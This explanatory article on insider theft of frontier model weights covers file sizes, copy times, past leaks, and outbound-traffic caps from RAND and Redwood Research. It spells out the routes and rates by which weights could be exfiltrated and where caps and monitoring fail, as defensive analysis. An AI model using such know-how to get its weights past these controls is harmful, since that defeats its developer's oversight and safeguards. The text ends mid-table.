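# File size of model weights and egress controls as barriers to theft by insiders

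## How large are frontier model weights, and how long do they take to copy?

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model predicts its training text well, and they then stay fixed while the model answers questions. Anyone who has the file and knows the architecture (how the numbers are combined) can run the model on suitable hardware without the developer's knowledge. For frontier models, the most capable of their time, the file takes up several hundred gigabytes to several terabytes. A terabyte (TB) is 10^12 bytes, and a byte is eight bits.

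Frontier model weights take up far more data than most of the documents that past leakers carried out on discs and thumb drives, and some people who work on AI security consider the file's size a protection in itself. The worry is mostly about insiders, who are people with authorized access to an organization's systems or premises, including contractors. Security specialists call the unauthorized removal of data exfiltration. The time an insider would need to copy the weights depends largely on the size of the file and the speed of whatever carries it.

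### What a thief gains

The American research organization RAND (2024) centered its study of AI security on the weights, mainly because of what they cost to produce. It cites about $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. One file condenses the results of that spending, the training data (rumored to exceed 10 TB for GPT-4) and the algorithmic work. RAND estimated that running the finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a token being a fragment of a word. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The prices are old now, but theft is attractive because training a model costs so much more than running it.

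A thief still needs hardware to run the model. The Austrian outlet news.at reports in *Mistral Large 4* that every example in the developer's documentation for that large 2026 model runs on eight graphics processors. A company or government already has those, while a lone employee with a grudge would probably have to rent them or pass the file on.

A developer's loss of control over a stolen model matters as much as the loss of money. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the head of the RAND team, pointed out that a developer's safeguards mostly stop working once somebody else runs the model. The developer can no longer watch what users ask, and the new owner can train away the model's refusals without much difficulty. When Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation arrives, Nevo thought it depended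 on the purpose. In a race between countries, a stolen model loses value over time, though it might still be worth years of progress to the thief. But a better model doesn't make the stolen one any safer if the fear is that somebody will use it to do something terrible.

### The size of the file

The size follows from two numbers:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

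Bits per parameter is the storage each weight takes up, commonly 16, 8 or 4 bits. Reducing the number of bits is called quantization. It works like rounding, shrinking the file but making the model somewhat less accurate, often not by much.

Mistral Large 4 is a convenient example because its French developer has disclosed its size, 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026). At 16 bits each, the parameters take up 1.05 × 10^12 × 16 ÷ 8 = 2.1 × 10^12 bytes, or 2.1 TB. At 8 bits they take up 1.05 TB, and at 4 bits about 0.53 TB. The model's image-reading component has 1.6 billion parameters, which take up only 3.2 GB at 16 bits.

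The size of the file depends on the total number of parameters. Mistral also lists 52 billion "active" parameters, which would take up only 104 GB at 16 bits, but these are just the ones the model uses for any single token. Mistral Large 4 is a mixture of experts, with 128 specialized sub-networks. Each step of computation uses four of them plus one that always runs. The next token may use a different four, so somebody who wants the whole model has to take all the parameters.

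Other large models of 2026 have public file sizes because their developers released the weights for download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K3* that its model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, by the software developer Simon Willison (2026), lists the download at 1.56 TB. Willison's *DeepSeek V4* (2026) lists DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April, at 1.6 trillion parameters and 865 GB. The chipmaker NVIDIA (2026) gives the same parameter count. The August update has 1.7 trillion parameters and takes up 893 GB, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026). Dividing each file's size in bits by the model's parameter count gives the average number of bits each parameter takes up.

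| Model | Parameters | Size at 16 bits (formula) | Published file | Bits per parameter (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 1.56 TB | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August | 1.7 trillion | 3.4 TB | 0.893 TB | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | 1.6 trillion | 3.2 TB | 0.865 TB | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 0.57 TB | 0.160 TB | 4.5 |

These developers already ship their models at a little over 4 bits per parameter. At exactly 4 bits, Kimi K3's file would be 1.4 TB, and the actual file is about 11% larger. Part of the excess comes from the number format, which adds a shared scaling factor to every small block of weights. The rest presumably comes from a few sensitive parts of the network that Moonshot left at higher precision and from rounding in the parameter count.

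Kimi K3's 1.56 TB file is the full model rather than a degraded copy, because Moonshot trained the model for 4-bit weights from the first stage of fine-tuning onward. The 16-bit figure therefore overstates how much data a thief would need to copy. An insider who could choose among copies would take the smallest one that still works well, and compression beyond ordinary quantization might shrink it further.

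Only estimates exist for the size of closed models' weights, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their flagship models. RAND wrote in 2024 that GPT-4's weights probably filled terabytes, but its source is a podcast interview with George Hotz, who runs a small AI hardware company and had no official figure. RAND adds that one can work out the ratio of parameters to storage from open models. That is reasonable, but it still requires guessing both the number of parameters and the bits per parameter, and using 16 bits instead of 4 makes the estimate four times larger.

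Open models show how much capability fits into a given file size. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, takes up 1.56 TB and is not far from the closed frontier of mid-2026. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Moonshot reports 88.3 for K3, 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 trails further behind on several other tests in the same table, and the closed labs have released stronger models since. Nobody outside the companies can say with much confidence whether the closed models are bigger.

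### The time to copy it

Network speeds are measured in bits per second and file sizes in bytes, so the transfer time is the file size times eight, divided by the network speed. A 2.1 TB file is 16.8 × 10^12 bits. The table gives transfer times for Mistral Large 4 at two precisions and for Kimi K3 as published.

| Rate | 2.1 TB (Mistral Large 4, 16 bits) | 1.56 TB (Kimi K3) | 0.53 TB (Mistral Large 4, 4 bits) |
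|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gb/s | 2.8 minutes | 2.1 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 10 Gb/s | 28 minutes | 21 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.7 hours | 3.5 hours | 1.2 hours |
| 100 Mb/s | 1.9 days | 1.4 days | 12 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 19 days | 14 days | 4.9 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 194 days | 144 days | 49 days |

These are best cases for the thief. Real transfers lose some capacity to overhead and have to share the line with other traffic.

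Copying time depends much more on the transfer rate than on the file size. The rate varies by a factor of 100,000 between the top and bottom rows. Excluding the small V4 Flash, the files discussed so far range from about half a terabyte to the 5.6 TB that Kimi K3 would need at 16 bits, roughly a factor of ten. A fast line can still copy a model ten times larger within a day, while a very slow line takes weeks to copy even a modest one.

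AI companies need fast lines. A developer that serves a model to millions of users has to load the weights onto a great many inference servers (the machines that hold the weights and produce the answers), and has to do so again for each new version. People inside the data center therefore copy the two-terabyte file quickly and routinely. Any delay has to come from a control at the edge, such as an upload limit, which caps the rate or the total amount of data that may leave the systems holding the weights.

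### Carrying it out by hand

A CD holds about 700 MB, so Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits would fill 3,000 of them, which would make a stack about 3.6 meters high without cases. This looks like a decisive obstacle to anyone who pictures a leaker carrying a disc in his bag.

File size no longer looks like a barrier once the weights are copied to portable storage. Retailers commonly sell pocket-sized solid-state drives that hold 2 TB or 4 TB. The 16-bit file is 100 GB too large for a 2 TB drive, so the thief needs two of those or one 4 TB drive. Kimi K3 fits on one 2 TB drive with room to spare. A memory card the size of a fingernail can hold 1 TB, enough for either release of DeepSeek V4 Pro or for Mistral Large 4 at 4 bits.

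Write speed also limits copying, but only mildly. At a sustained 1 GB per second, writing 2.1 TB to a drive takes 35 minutes. Many good portable drives are advertised at about that speed but slow down during long writes. At 100 MB per second, a more realistic speed for cheap devices, the copy takes just under six hours, which is awkward for someone who has to stay near the machine but fits within a working day.

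File size delays a thief only where something limits the transfer rate or the choice of medium. With an open port, an unmonitored fast connection and a drive from an electronics shop, an insider can copy two terabytes in somewhere between half an hour and an afternoon. If the only way out is a connection capped at 1 Mb/s, copying the same file takes more than six months.

### Which insider?

All of this assumes that the insider can read the entire file. Insiders at an AI company have very different levels of access, and most can't read the whole file, or at least don't need to be able to.

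A researcher who works with the model every day sends it prompts, runs experiments, and perhaps trains variants of it. RAND observes that most such uses do not require free read access to the full weights, and it recommends software interfaces that let authorized users work with the model while making it hard to copy. With a good interface of this kind, the researcher never has direct access to a 2.1 TB file, so its size has little bearing on whether she could steal the weights. She does know the architecture, which is tiny by comparison and which RAND considers harder to secure than the weights.

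A systems administrator is closer to the case in the table. Administrators manage the storage, move the file between machines and set other people's permissions, so they may well be able to read the whole file at full network speed. Depending on how the organization divides the work, they may also manage the logs that would record the copying.

A data-center technician may be able to steal the weights without spending any time copying them, because some of the drives in the machines he handles already contain them and he could take one out of the building. Encryption protects against this if the keys are stored elsewhere, but the size of the file adds very little protection.

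Employees of a cloud partner, the company that owns the data center or runs the model for the developer, may have an administrator's or a technician's powers. But their employer sets its own hiring checks and its own rules about what people may bring to work. RAND lists vendors with access to information as a possible attack route, and it also treats a model that a separate organization runs on its own premises as a distinct environment that needs protection.

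The risk of insider theft depends on how many people have full read access, whatever their job titles. In the interview by Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo asks the listener to imagine 50 employees with that access, each of whom the company is 98% sure would never steal the weights. If the cases are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64% (1 − 0.98^50). The 98% is Nevo's illustration, not a measured figure, and the result depends heavily on it. At 99.9% per person, the chance of theft falls to about 5%. Cutting the group to ten people at the original 98% lowers it to 18%.

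The experts RAND interviewed broadly agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but they disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless that number was reduced to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

### RAND's security levels and its premise about size

RAND sorts protection into five security levels, and much of the later discussion of weight theft uses them as a common scale. Each level names the attackers whom a system should be able to stop:

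- **SL1:** amateurs, including hobbyist hackers and people who attack at random.
- **SL2:** professionals acting on opportunity, with moderate effort or no particular target.
- **SL3:** cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders such as disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level.

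RAND's security levels first cover insiders at SL3. RAND explicitly excludes them from SL2, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. An employee whom a foreign intelligence service has bribed, threatened or planted is harder to stop than a disgruntled one, and presumably falls under the state operations covered by SL4 and SL5.

In the same study, RAND lists the idea that size protects the weights as one of two technical assumptions about frontier models. It writes that the models are large, with weights reaching terabytes, and expects them to grow substantially, which makes theft "easier to monitor or prevent". RAND offers no measurement for this and doesn't treat it as a finding. Size makes theft easier to monitor only if somebody is monitoring, and the speed of the line then determines how long they have to react. At 10 Gb/s, an alarm that goes off at the first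 byte leaves 28 minutes to stop the transfer of a 2.1 TB file.

Parameter counts have grown as expected, but file sizes have grown less. DeepSeek's V3.2 had 685 billion parameters, and V4 Pro, which followed within months, had 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek stored V3.2 mostly at 8 bits per parameter, which makes a file of roughly 0.69 TB. V4 Pro uses fewer bits per parameter, so its file is 0.865 TB, only about a quarter larger, even though it has more than twice as many parameters. Developers can reduce the bits per parameter only so far, so files may grow faster from here. For now, the premise that frontier weights fill terabytes holds, but only barely for some of the largest open models.

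RAND's benchmarks include a hardware-enforced limit on output rate, which would make large weights slow to copy out. This limit first appears at SL4, one level above the level RAND designed with insiders in mind.

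## How much data have earlier leakers carried out, and on what?

Governments have a longer and better documented history of insider theft than AI companies, because people who take classified material tend to end up in court. Most of the figures come from four records. Chelsea Manning's *Statement in Support of Providence Inquiry* (2013) describes her copying to the military judge weighing her guilty plea. The House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) covers Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying. Federal prosecutors' *Government’s Response to Defendant’s Motion for a Detention Hearing* (2016) estimates how much another NSA contractor, Harold Martin, hoarded. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) covers the loss of the agency's hacking tools, for which a jury later convicted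 one of its software developers, Joshua Schulte.

The table also lists Reality Winner and Jack Teixeira, who took very little by volume.

| Leaker | Volume | Medium | Period | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chelsea Manning | Hundreds of thousands of reports and cables, at most about 7 GB on disc | Rewritable CDs | January to May 2010 | Army intelligence analyst with full access to two war databases |
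| Edward Snowden | 1.5 million documents by the official count, which is disputed | Removable media | July 2012 to May 2013 | Systems administrator, later analyst |
| Harold Martin | About 50 TB on his devices, plus six boxes of paper | Hard drives, thumb drives, optical discs, computers, paper | Up to 20 years, ending in 2016 | Contractor with a Top Secret clearance |
| Joshua Schulte | 180 GB to 34 TB | Not given in the CIA's published findings | Spring 2016 | Software developer on the network concerned |
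| Reality Winner | One report of about five pages | Paper | A single day in May 2017 | Contractor working as a linguist |
| Jack Teixeira | Classified pages, typed out or photographed | Text and photographs | 2022 to 2023 | Computer technician in the Air National Guard |

### From gigabytes to terabytes

Manning's largest haul by number of items was the war logs, short reports that soldiers filed on single events such as a roadside bomb or a firefight. The military's charge sheet put the number at more than 380,000 from Iraq and more than 90,000 from Afghanistan. Manning told the judge that all of them fit on one CD after compression. Manning put the diplomatic cables on another disc. *WikiLeaks* (2011), an article from the London think tank Chatham House, puts the number of cables at 251,287.

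Manning gave no sizes in gigabytes, but her statement describes about ten CDs at most, which would hold 7 GB if full. Some of the contents were compressed, so the unpacked files would be larger. The only published size comes from a less official source. *Full database of WikiLeaks diplomatic cables appears online* (l33tdawg, 2011), a post on a computer-security news site, gave 1.73 GB for the file of cables then circulating online, or about 7 kilobytes per cable. The file is two and a half times as large as a CD can hold, so presumably either Manning compressed the cables before saving them to disc or somebody reformatted them later. Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights would take up more than 200 times as much space as everything on her discs.

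Snowden's case is harder to measure because the parties disagree on the number of documents. Business Insider's *NSA* gives several counts. Glenn Greenwald, one of the journalists who met Snowden in Hong Kong, at first put the number at 10,000 files. Keith Alexander, who then ran the NSA, said Snowden had taken as many as 200,000, and the agency later told CBS it was 1.7 million. Greenwald was counting what he and a colleague received, while the NSA was estimating everything Snowden had removed.

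The House Intelligence Committee put the total at about 1.5 million documents from two classified networks, excluding 374,000 blank ones. It took the number from the intelligence agencies and did not interview Snowden. Alexander later told an Australian newspaper that he didn't think anybody really knew what Snowden had taken. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (2014), an advocacy group, quoted him in a post objecting to reporters repeating the 1.7 million figure as fact.

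The committee's published text doesn't give the size of the 1.5 million documents in bytes, but it cites testimony that a printout would make a pile more than three miles high. At a tenth of a millimeter per sheet, that is about 48 million pages. Officials have used very different rates to convert pages to bytes. The CIA task force equated 180 GB with 11.6 million pages in Microsoft Word, or about 64,000 pages per gigabyte. Martin's prosecutors used only 10,000 pages per gigabyte because they were assuming pages with images. Snowden's documents would come to 0.75 TB at the CIA's rate and 4.8 TB at the prosecutors' rate. These estimates are very rough, partly because the height of the pile must also be based on assumptions, but they put Snowden's haul in the same range as the weights of a large open model.

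Martin is the clearest candidate for having taken home more data than a frontier model contains. According to the U.S. government, investigators seized dozens of computers and storage devices holding "conservatively, fifty terabytes" of information. Fifty terabytes is enough for 32 copies of Kimi K3. The classified material dated from 1996 to 2016, and Martin admitted regularly taking documents and digital files home over many years.

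The 50 TB is an estimate of everything on the seized devices, made before investigators had worked out what was classified or where it had come from. Some of it may well have been Martin's own files, ordinary software or duplicates. The prosecutors also had a reason to stress the volume, since they were arguing that the judge should keep him in jail. They expected much of the material to be national defense information, but no trial tested this. *Government's Brief in Response to Order Dated February 16, 2018* (2018) lists twenty counts under the Espionage Act, and Martin pleaded guilty to one of them in 2019. Even if only a twentieth of the data came from government systems, that would be 2.5 TB, which is still more than Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits.

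A CIA task force assessed that an employee stole at least 180 GB and perhaps as much as 34 TB in the spring of 2016. The upper figure is about 190 times the lower one, so the case can be used to support very different conclusions. 180 GB is slightly more than the 160 GB of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a small model by 2026 standards, and about a fifth of the size of V4 Pro. 34 TB is enough for 21 copies of Kimi K3.

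The task force couldn't narrow the range because the network lacked user activity monitoring and thorough server logs. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Senator Ron Wyden asked the Justice Department for the task force's findings after prosecutors mentioned them in the Schulte case. A redacted excerpt of the report became public when Wyden attached it to a letter criticizing the intelligence agencies' exemption from basic federal cybersecurity rules.

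### The folder that was "harder to export"

The stolen CIA tools came from a development network, where a separate folder called Gold held the final versions of all the tools and their source code. In the CIA report, the task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks, which published the stolen material, did not have this folder, partly because its size, several terabytes, made it harder to export. The task force also noted that Gold was better protected than the rest of the network, and that WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools from another part of the network although Gold held newer ones that were easier to use.

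This is the same idea as RAND's premise about large weights, but investigators applied it to a real theft. Several terabytes is also about the size of a frontier model. The evidence is weaker than it looks, however. The task force inferred what WikiLeaks had from what WikiLeaks had chosen to publish. If Gold was both large and better protected, nobody can tell from the outcome how much its size contributed. The judgment also covers only what WikiLeaks had, and the employee may have copied more than he passed on.

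The upper estimate also fits oddly, because a thief who left with 34 TB could have carried a folder of several terabytes and still had most of his space left. Perhaps 34 TB was just the most that anyone could have taken given the gaps in the logs, so the figure would reflect how little the CIA knew more than how much was stolen. The redactions leave this open.

### The two leaks of language-model weights

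Leaks of model weights offer a closer comparison, but the two best-known cases involve much smaller files. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with roughly 7 to 65 billion parameters, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later an anonymous user of the message board 4chan posted a link that let anyone download the set. That person was presumably an approved researcher or had got the files from one.

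The four LLaMA models have about 117 billion parameters in total, which take up 235 GB at 16 bits each. The largest model accounts for 130 GB. Downloading all four over a 100 Mb/s connection takes a little more than five hours, so their size was at most an inconvenience.

The other leak came from Mistral. At the end of January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model named "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, soon confirmed that it was an older Mistral model, and said that an overenthusiastic employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantized copy. At 16 bits per parameter, a model of this size takes up 140 GB. The largest uploaded file used between 5 and 6 bits per parameter and came to just under 50 GB, which fits on a cheap thumb drive. Despite the lower precision, people who ran the files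 noticed how much the answers resembled those of Mistral's paid models.

In both cases the developer had already given the files to outsiders, so nobody had to get them past a guarded network or a checkpoint. The leaks are therefore not evidence of whether the files' size would have made that harder. They show that an insider with access to the weights may work for another organization and may have a copy much smaller than the developer's.

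As of October 2026, no theft of a closed frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. This is somewhat reassuring, but a theft would not necessarily come to light. The CIA learned of its own loss about a year later, when WikiLeaks announced it. Its task force added that if the thief had worked for a foreign state and nobody had published the data, the agency might still not have known. A government that stole a competitor's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret and use them.

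### Part of an archive and part of a model

An incomplete copy is worth more with documents than with weights, because a document leak can do harm from its first page. Before sending any cables in bulk, Manning uploaded a single one, just over two pages long, and WikiLeaks published it within hours. Winner's entire leak was about five pages on Russian interference in the 2016 election. According to the House Intelligence Committee, press outlets had used less than 0.1% of Snowden's documents by August 2016. That means fewer than 1,500 files were enough to start a worldwide argument about surveillance.

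A document thief can also take the most damaging reports first, and if something interrupts him, he keeps what he has. One of Manning's later discs, with the cables from March and April 2010, turned out to be corrupted, but this did not affect the quarter of a million cables she had already sent.

Model weights have no equivalent of the five most important pages that a leaker could pick out of a set of documents. A language model passes each token through a long series of layers, and each layer works on the previous layer's output. Someone who has copied only the first two thirds of the layers can compute intermediate numbers but lacks the part that turns them into words. If the missing pieces are scattered through the file, every layer is damaged.

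A partial copy of a model can have some value. A mixture-of-experts model such as Mistral Large 4 could run without some of its sub-networks, called experts, but its answers would be worse by an amount that depends on which ones are missing. Engineers sometimes deliberately remove experts or whole layers from open models, then train the remainder for a while to repair the damage. A state or a large company could try the same with a stolen fragment, and starting from most of a frontier model may cost considerably less than starting from nothing. A fragment is much less useful to a lone leaker who wants to post a working model on the internet.

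Because of this difference, defenders can still usefully intervene late in a theft of weights, which they never could with documents. Kimi K3 takes 144 days to copy at 1 Mb/s. If the security staff notice on day 100, the thief has 69% of the file but perhaps only a small part of its value. With 69% of a document archive, he would have most of what he wanted, probably including the most valuable documents. The advantage disappears if the thief can return for the remaining 31% of the weights, so the staff have to identify him or close the route he used, as well as stop the transfer.

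Slow theft is also less practical for model weights than for documents. Martin's papers from the 1990s were still sensitive enough to interest prosecutors in 2016, and he could add to them at any time. His 50 TB over twenty years averages 7 GB a day. That figure is an upper bound, and he can't have collected the data evenly, because storage devices were so small in 1996. At 7 GB a day, copying Mistral Large 4 at 16 bits would take about ten months. By then the developer may have released a better model, and pieces of the new version generally can't be combined with pieces of the old one.

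### What the terabytes had to get past

The small volumes in the older cases don't show that an insider would be unable to carry out terabytes. Manning used CDs because they had enough room for what she took. Complete tables of reports from two wars fitted on discs she could carry in a pocket, so capacity never forced her to leave anything important behind. Martin needed more room and used hard drives.

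The Martin and Schulte cases make it likely that terabytes have already left classified facilities, though nearly all the evidence for this comes from Martin's case, because the lower end of the CIA's estimate for Schulte is below a quarter of a terabyte. The CIA task force found that users of the agency's development network shared administrator passwords, that there were no effective controls on removable media, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. Stealing a terabyte there would have taken longer than stealing a gigabyte but would hardly have been more difficult. The CIA case shows the danger of weak security, and it would be unfair to use it as evidence against a company that caps its outbound traffic and controls its ports.

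The other cases are harder to blame on neglect. Martin's prosecutors wrote that he had defeated "myriad, expensive controls" as a trusted insider, though the U.S. government didn't specify which of them applied to the bulk of the data. A cap on the outside network connection would not have stopped Manning or Snowden, because both carried their copies out on portable media. The cap would also have needed rules about what people may plug in and carry out of the building.

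Snowden's position was the closest to that of an administrator at an AI company. His job included moving large numbers of files between servers, and the House Intelligence Committee found that, for this reason, his copying inside the network set off no alerts for abnormal traffic. A colleague noticed that his personal network drive was much fuller than other people's and asked him about it, but Snowden had a work-related explanation. The question didn't stop him, since large volumes were normal in his job. Administrators who load two-terabyte files onto inference servers can explain large transfers even more easily. Monitoring for volume alone is therefore more likely to work at the boundary of the network than inside it.

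## How do limits on outbound traffic protect weights, and who uses them?

A language model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. A page of plain text is about 3 KB, so Kimi K3's 1.56 TB of weights take up as much space as roughly 500 million pages. A company that sells access to a model has to send answers out of its data center, but it rarely has to send out the weights. It could therefore set a limit on outgoing traffic that is high enough for the answers but far too low for the weights.

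A strict enough cap on outbound traffic can stop a theft that nobody detects. Someone who has taken over the inference servers, or who administers them, still can't send two terabytes through a connection limited to a few gigabytes a year. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, developed this argument in *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (February 2024).

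### Tokens per parameter

The strictest version of the limit would keep all the data that ever leaves the servers, over the model's whole life, below the size of the weights. Whether a company can run a service that way depends on a ratio:

total output ÷ file size = tokens written per parameter × bits per token ÷ bits per parameter

Greenblatt expected the number of tokens to stay fairly modest for a company's best model, because a company that planned to spend vastly more on running a model than on training it would usually do better to train a stronger one. He guessed that a model would process at most ten to a hundred times as many tokens in use as in training, and perhaps notably fewer. Chinchilla scaling, a rule of thumb, calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. Many of the tokens processed in use are input, such as the user's question, and don't have to leave the data center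 because the user already has them.

Suppose a model generates 20 tokens per parameter over its lifetime, as many as it was trained on, and a thief would steal the weights at 4 bits each. If each outgoing token compresses to 1 bit, the total output is five times the size of the weights. At 0.1 bit per token, it is half their size. With ten times as many tokens, the output is larger than the weights even at 0.1 bit per token. The strictest version of the cap therefore works only if the answers compress extremely well and the model doesn't generate too many of them.

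Greenblatt called the ratio of generated tokens to parameters his main source of uncertainty. He expected the scheme to work less well for the cheaper models that companies train for mass use, because these generate far more tokens per parameter.

### Compressing the answers

Language models choose each token from a vocabulary that often has around 100,000 entries, so sending a token's number takes about 17 bits. Greenblatt's method gets far below that by using a second, weaker model whose theft the company could tolerate. To protect GPT-5, for example, OpenAI might have used GPT-4 or GPT-3.5.

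An inner data center holds the strong model, and an outer one deals with the customers. Both have a copy of the weaker model, which the company has trained to imitate the strong one. A question then goes through four steps:

1. The outer center passes the question inward with an ID number and the random numbers that the strong model will use to choose its words.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
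3. The inner center encodes the answer using the weaker model's predictions and sends out only the code and the ID.
4. The outer center runs the same weaker model to turn the code back into the full answer.

The encoding method, arithmetic coding, uses few bits for tokens the weaker model rated likely and many for those it rated unlikely. A token to which the weaker model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.014 bits at 99%, 1 bit at 50%, and 6.6 bits at 1%. For an average of 0.1 bits per token, the weaker model typically has to give about 93% to whatever the strong model writes next. This is difficult because customers pay for the strong model to write things the weaker one wouldn't. Greenblatt proposed training the strong model to give shorter and more predictable answers wherever this barely reduces quality.

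His colleague Fabien Roger tested the compression on a small scale. Roger trained a larger model from Pythia, a family of open research models, on Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. He then trained a smaller Pythia model on the larger one's answers and measured how well it predicted new ones. The answers compressed to less than 1 bit per token, and with a fixed gap in size between the two models, compression improved as both grew. Redwood Research still thought compression was unlikely to get below 0.1 bit per token without further measures. Roger had the larger model always pick its most likely next token, whereas commercial services usually add some randomness, which may make answers harder to compress.

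A company can also send out fewer tokens. If the model writes several drafts and picks the best, the rejected drafts can stay inside the data center, and so can most of the long reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Researchers who use the model heavily could work on machines next to the data center, with a second cap on traffic between those machines and the outside world.

### The estimate for GPT-6

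To check whether limiting outbound traffic could work, Greenblatt roughly estimated the size of the weights for GPT-6, which in 2024 was a hypothetical model two generations after GPT-4. He assumed that GPT-4's compressed weights took up 10^12 bytes (1 TB) and that each generation would have ten times as many parameters. GPT-6's compressed weights would then take up 10^14 bytes (100 TB).

For the output, he imagined GPT-6 writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on earth. At 0.1 bit per token, those 8 × 10^14 tokens would take up 8 × 10^13 bits, or 10 TB. The books would be a tenth of the size of the weights, so the company could deliver all of them without sending out enough data to hold the model.

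At 1 bit per token, close to what Roger's experiment supports, the books take up 100 TB, the same as the weights. The limit then no longer strictly guarantees that the weights can't get out, although a thief would still need to use every outgoing bit.

Greenblatt later added a second estimate of the output, based on a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 wrote a tenth of them, it produced around 2 × 10^12 tokens in six months. Multiplying by ten for each generation gives 2 × 10^14 tokens for GPT-6, a quarter of the figure from the books.

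Greenblatt's assumed file size of 100 TB seems less reliable than either estimate of the output. He noted that he was ignoring improvements in efficiency, which could make the model considerably smaller. The largest open models of 2026 are far smaller than that. The table compares his token counts with 100 TB and with the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3.

| Tokens written | Bits per token | Total output | Compared with 100 TB | Compared with 1.56 TB |
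|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 10^14 | 0.1 | 10 TB | 0.1 times | 6.4 times |
| 8 × 10^14 | 1 | 100 TB | 1 times | 64 times |
| 2 × 10^14 | 0.1 | 2.5 TB | 0.025 times | 1.6 times |
| 2 × 10^14 | 1 | 25 TB | 0.25 times | 16 times |

Kimi K3 may never generate as much text as the last column assumes. But if a closed model of about the same size became as popular as Greenblatt imagined GPT-6 would be, its answers would take up more space than its weights, even at 0.1 bit per token. The guarantee weakens whenever developers fit more capability into a smaller file.

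Greenblatt said that he wasn't a security expert, had spent 30 to 50 hours thinking about the idea, and hadn't had specialists review the post. He gave about a 25% chance that a company could use the scheme fairly cheaply to ensure nobody extracts the weights without getting past the data center's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance to the weaker claim that compressing the answers and restricting uploads is a useful line of defense even without strong guarantees.

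The weaker claim fits the table better. If the outgoing traffic is 16 times the size of the weights, a thief needs to hijack about 6% of it, and Greenblatt thought this would be hard to do unnoticed. Fake customers would have to generate enormous traffic, and real customers might notice tampering with their answers. He also proposed that the company regularly rearrange the weights without changing the model's behavior, so that pieces copied in different weeks don't fit together without further work.

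### Does a popular service send out too much?

Critics of upload limits point to the traffic of the largest services. One version of their argument, from an online exchange in late 2025, is based on Altman's figure of 100 billion words a day, estimated at about 200 GB. It assumes a cap of 800 GB a day to allow for growth and other kinds of data. A thief who used the whole allowance could take a 1 TB model in 30 hours.

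The 200 GB figure assumes two bytes per word, which is too low for plain text. An English word and the space after it average about six bytes, so 100 billion words take up about 600 GB. Three words make about four tokens, so OpenAI's daily output was about 133 billion tokens, or about 267 GB at two bytes each. Encoding the tokens at 1 bit each would reduce this to 17 GB, and at 0.1 bit each to 1.7 GB, which would fit on an old thumb drive.

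A defender can also reply that a large company spreads this traffic across many data centers, each of which can have its own lower cap. The critic countered with the example of Google, whose volume had grown to about a quadrillion tokens a month by July 2025. If a tenth of those were output (a guess based on another service's statistics), Google was sending out 10^14 tokens a month, or 6.7 TB a day at two bytes per token. Split evenly, ten data centers would each send about 670 GB a day. At that rate, Kimi K3's weights could leave one data center in two and a half days.

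Here too, the time a theft would take depends on compression. At 1 bit per token, each of the ten sites sends 42 GB a day, and a thief who used all of one site's traffic would need 37 days to send out Kimi K3's weights. At 0.1 bit per token, he would need about a year. Google's total presumably also includes much work by models far smaller than its best one, which could run in other buildings under looser rules.

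Dividing the traffic helps only if the thief is confined to one site. An administrator with the same powers at all ten sites could take a different tenth of the file from each, and the file would leave at the combined rate. Small separate caps therefore need separate administrators, which is expensive, and companies like to run their data centers centrally.

### The caps that RAND and the SL5 authors propose

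RAND recommends caps at two of its security levels. At SL3, the first level that covers insiders, the cap is one of several possible ways to let researchers work with the weights but not copy them. Researchers could run any code on a protected server, but the server's total output per year would stay below, for example, 1% of the size of the weights. RAND also suggests an output connection limited to 400 KB an hour, and a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher.

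At SL4 the cap covers every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world. RAND gives the example of a cap of 5% of the weights' size per year, enforced in hardware, for instance with cables that can't carry more. It says more research is needed to set the threshold properly.

RAND advises organizations to treat the weights as at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, because thieves could store each weight in 4 bits, part of a mixture-of-experts model might already be dangerous, and there may be other ways to reduce the size. The table applies the proposed caps to Kimi K3's file, and its last column assumes a thief needs only a tenth of the file. This assumption is stricter than RAND's advice because the file already uses close to 4 bits per parameter.

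| Cap | Allowance per year | Average rate | Time for 1.56 TB | Time for a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
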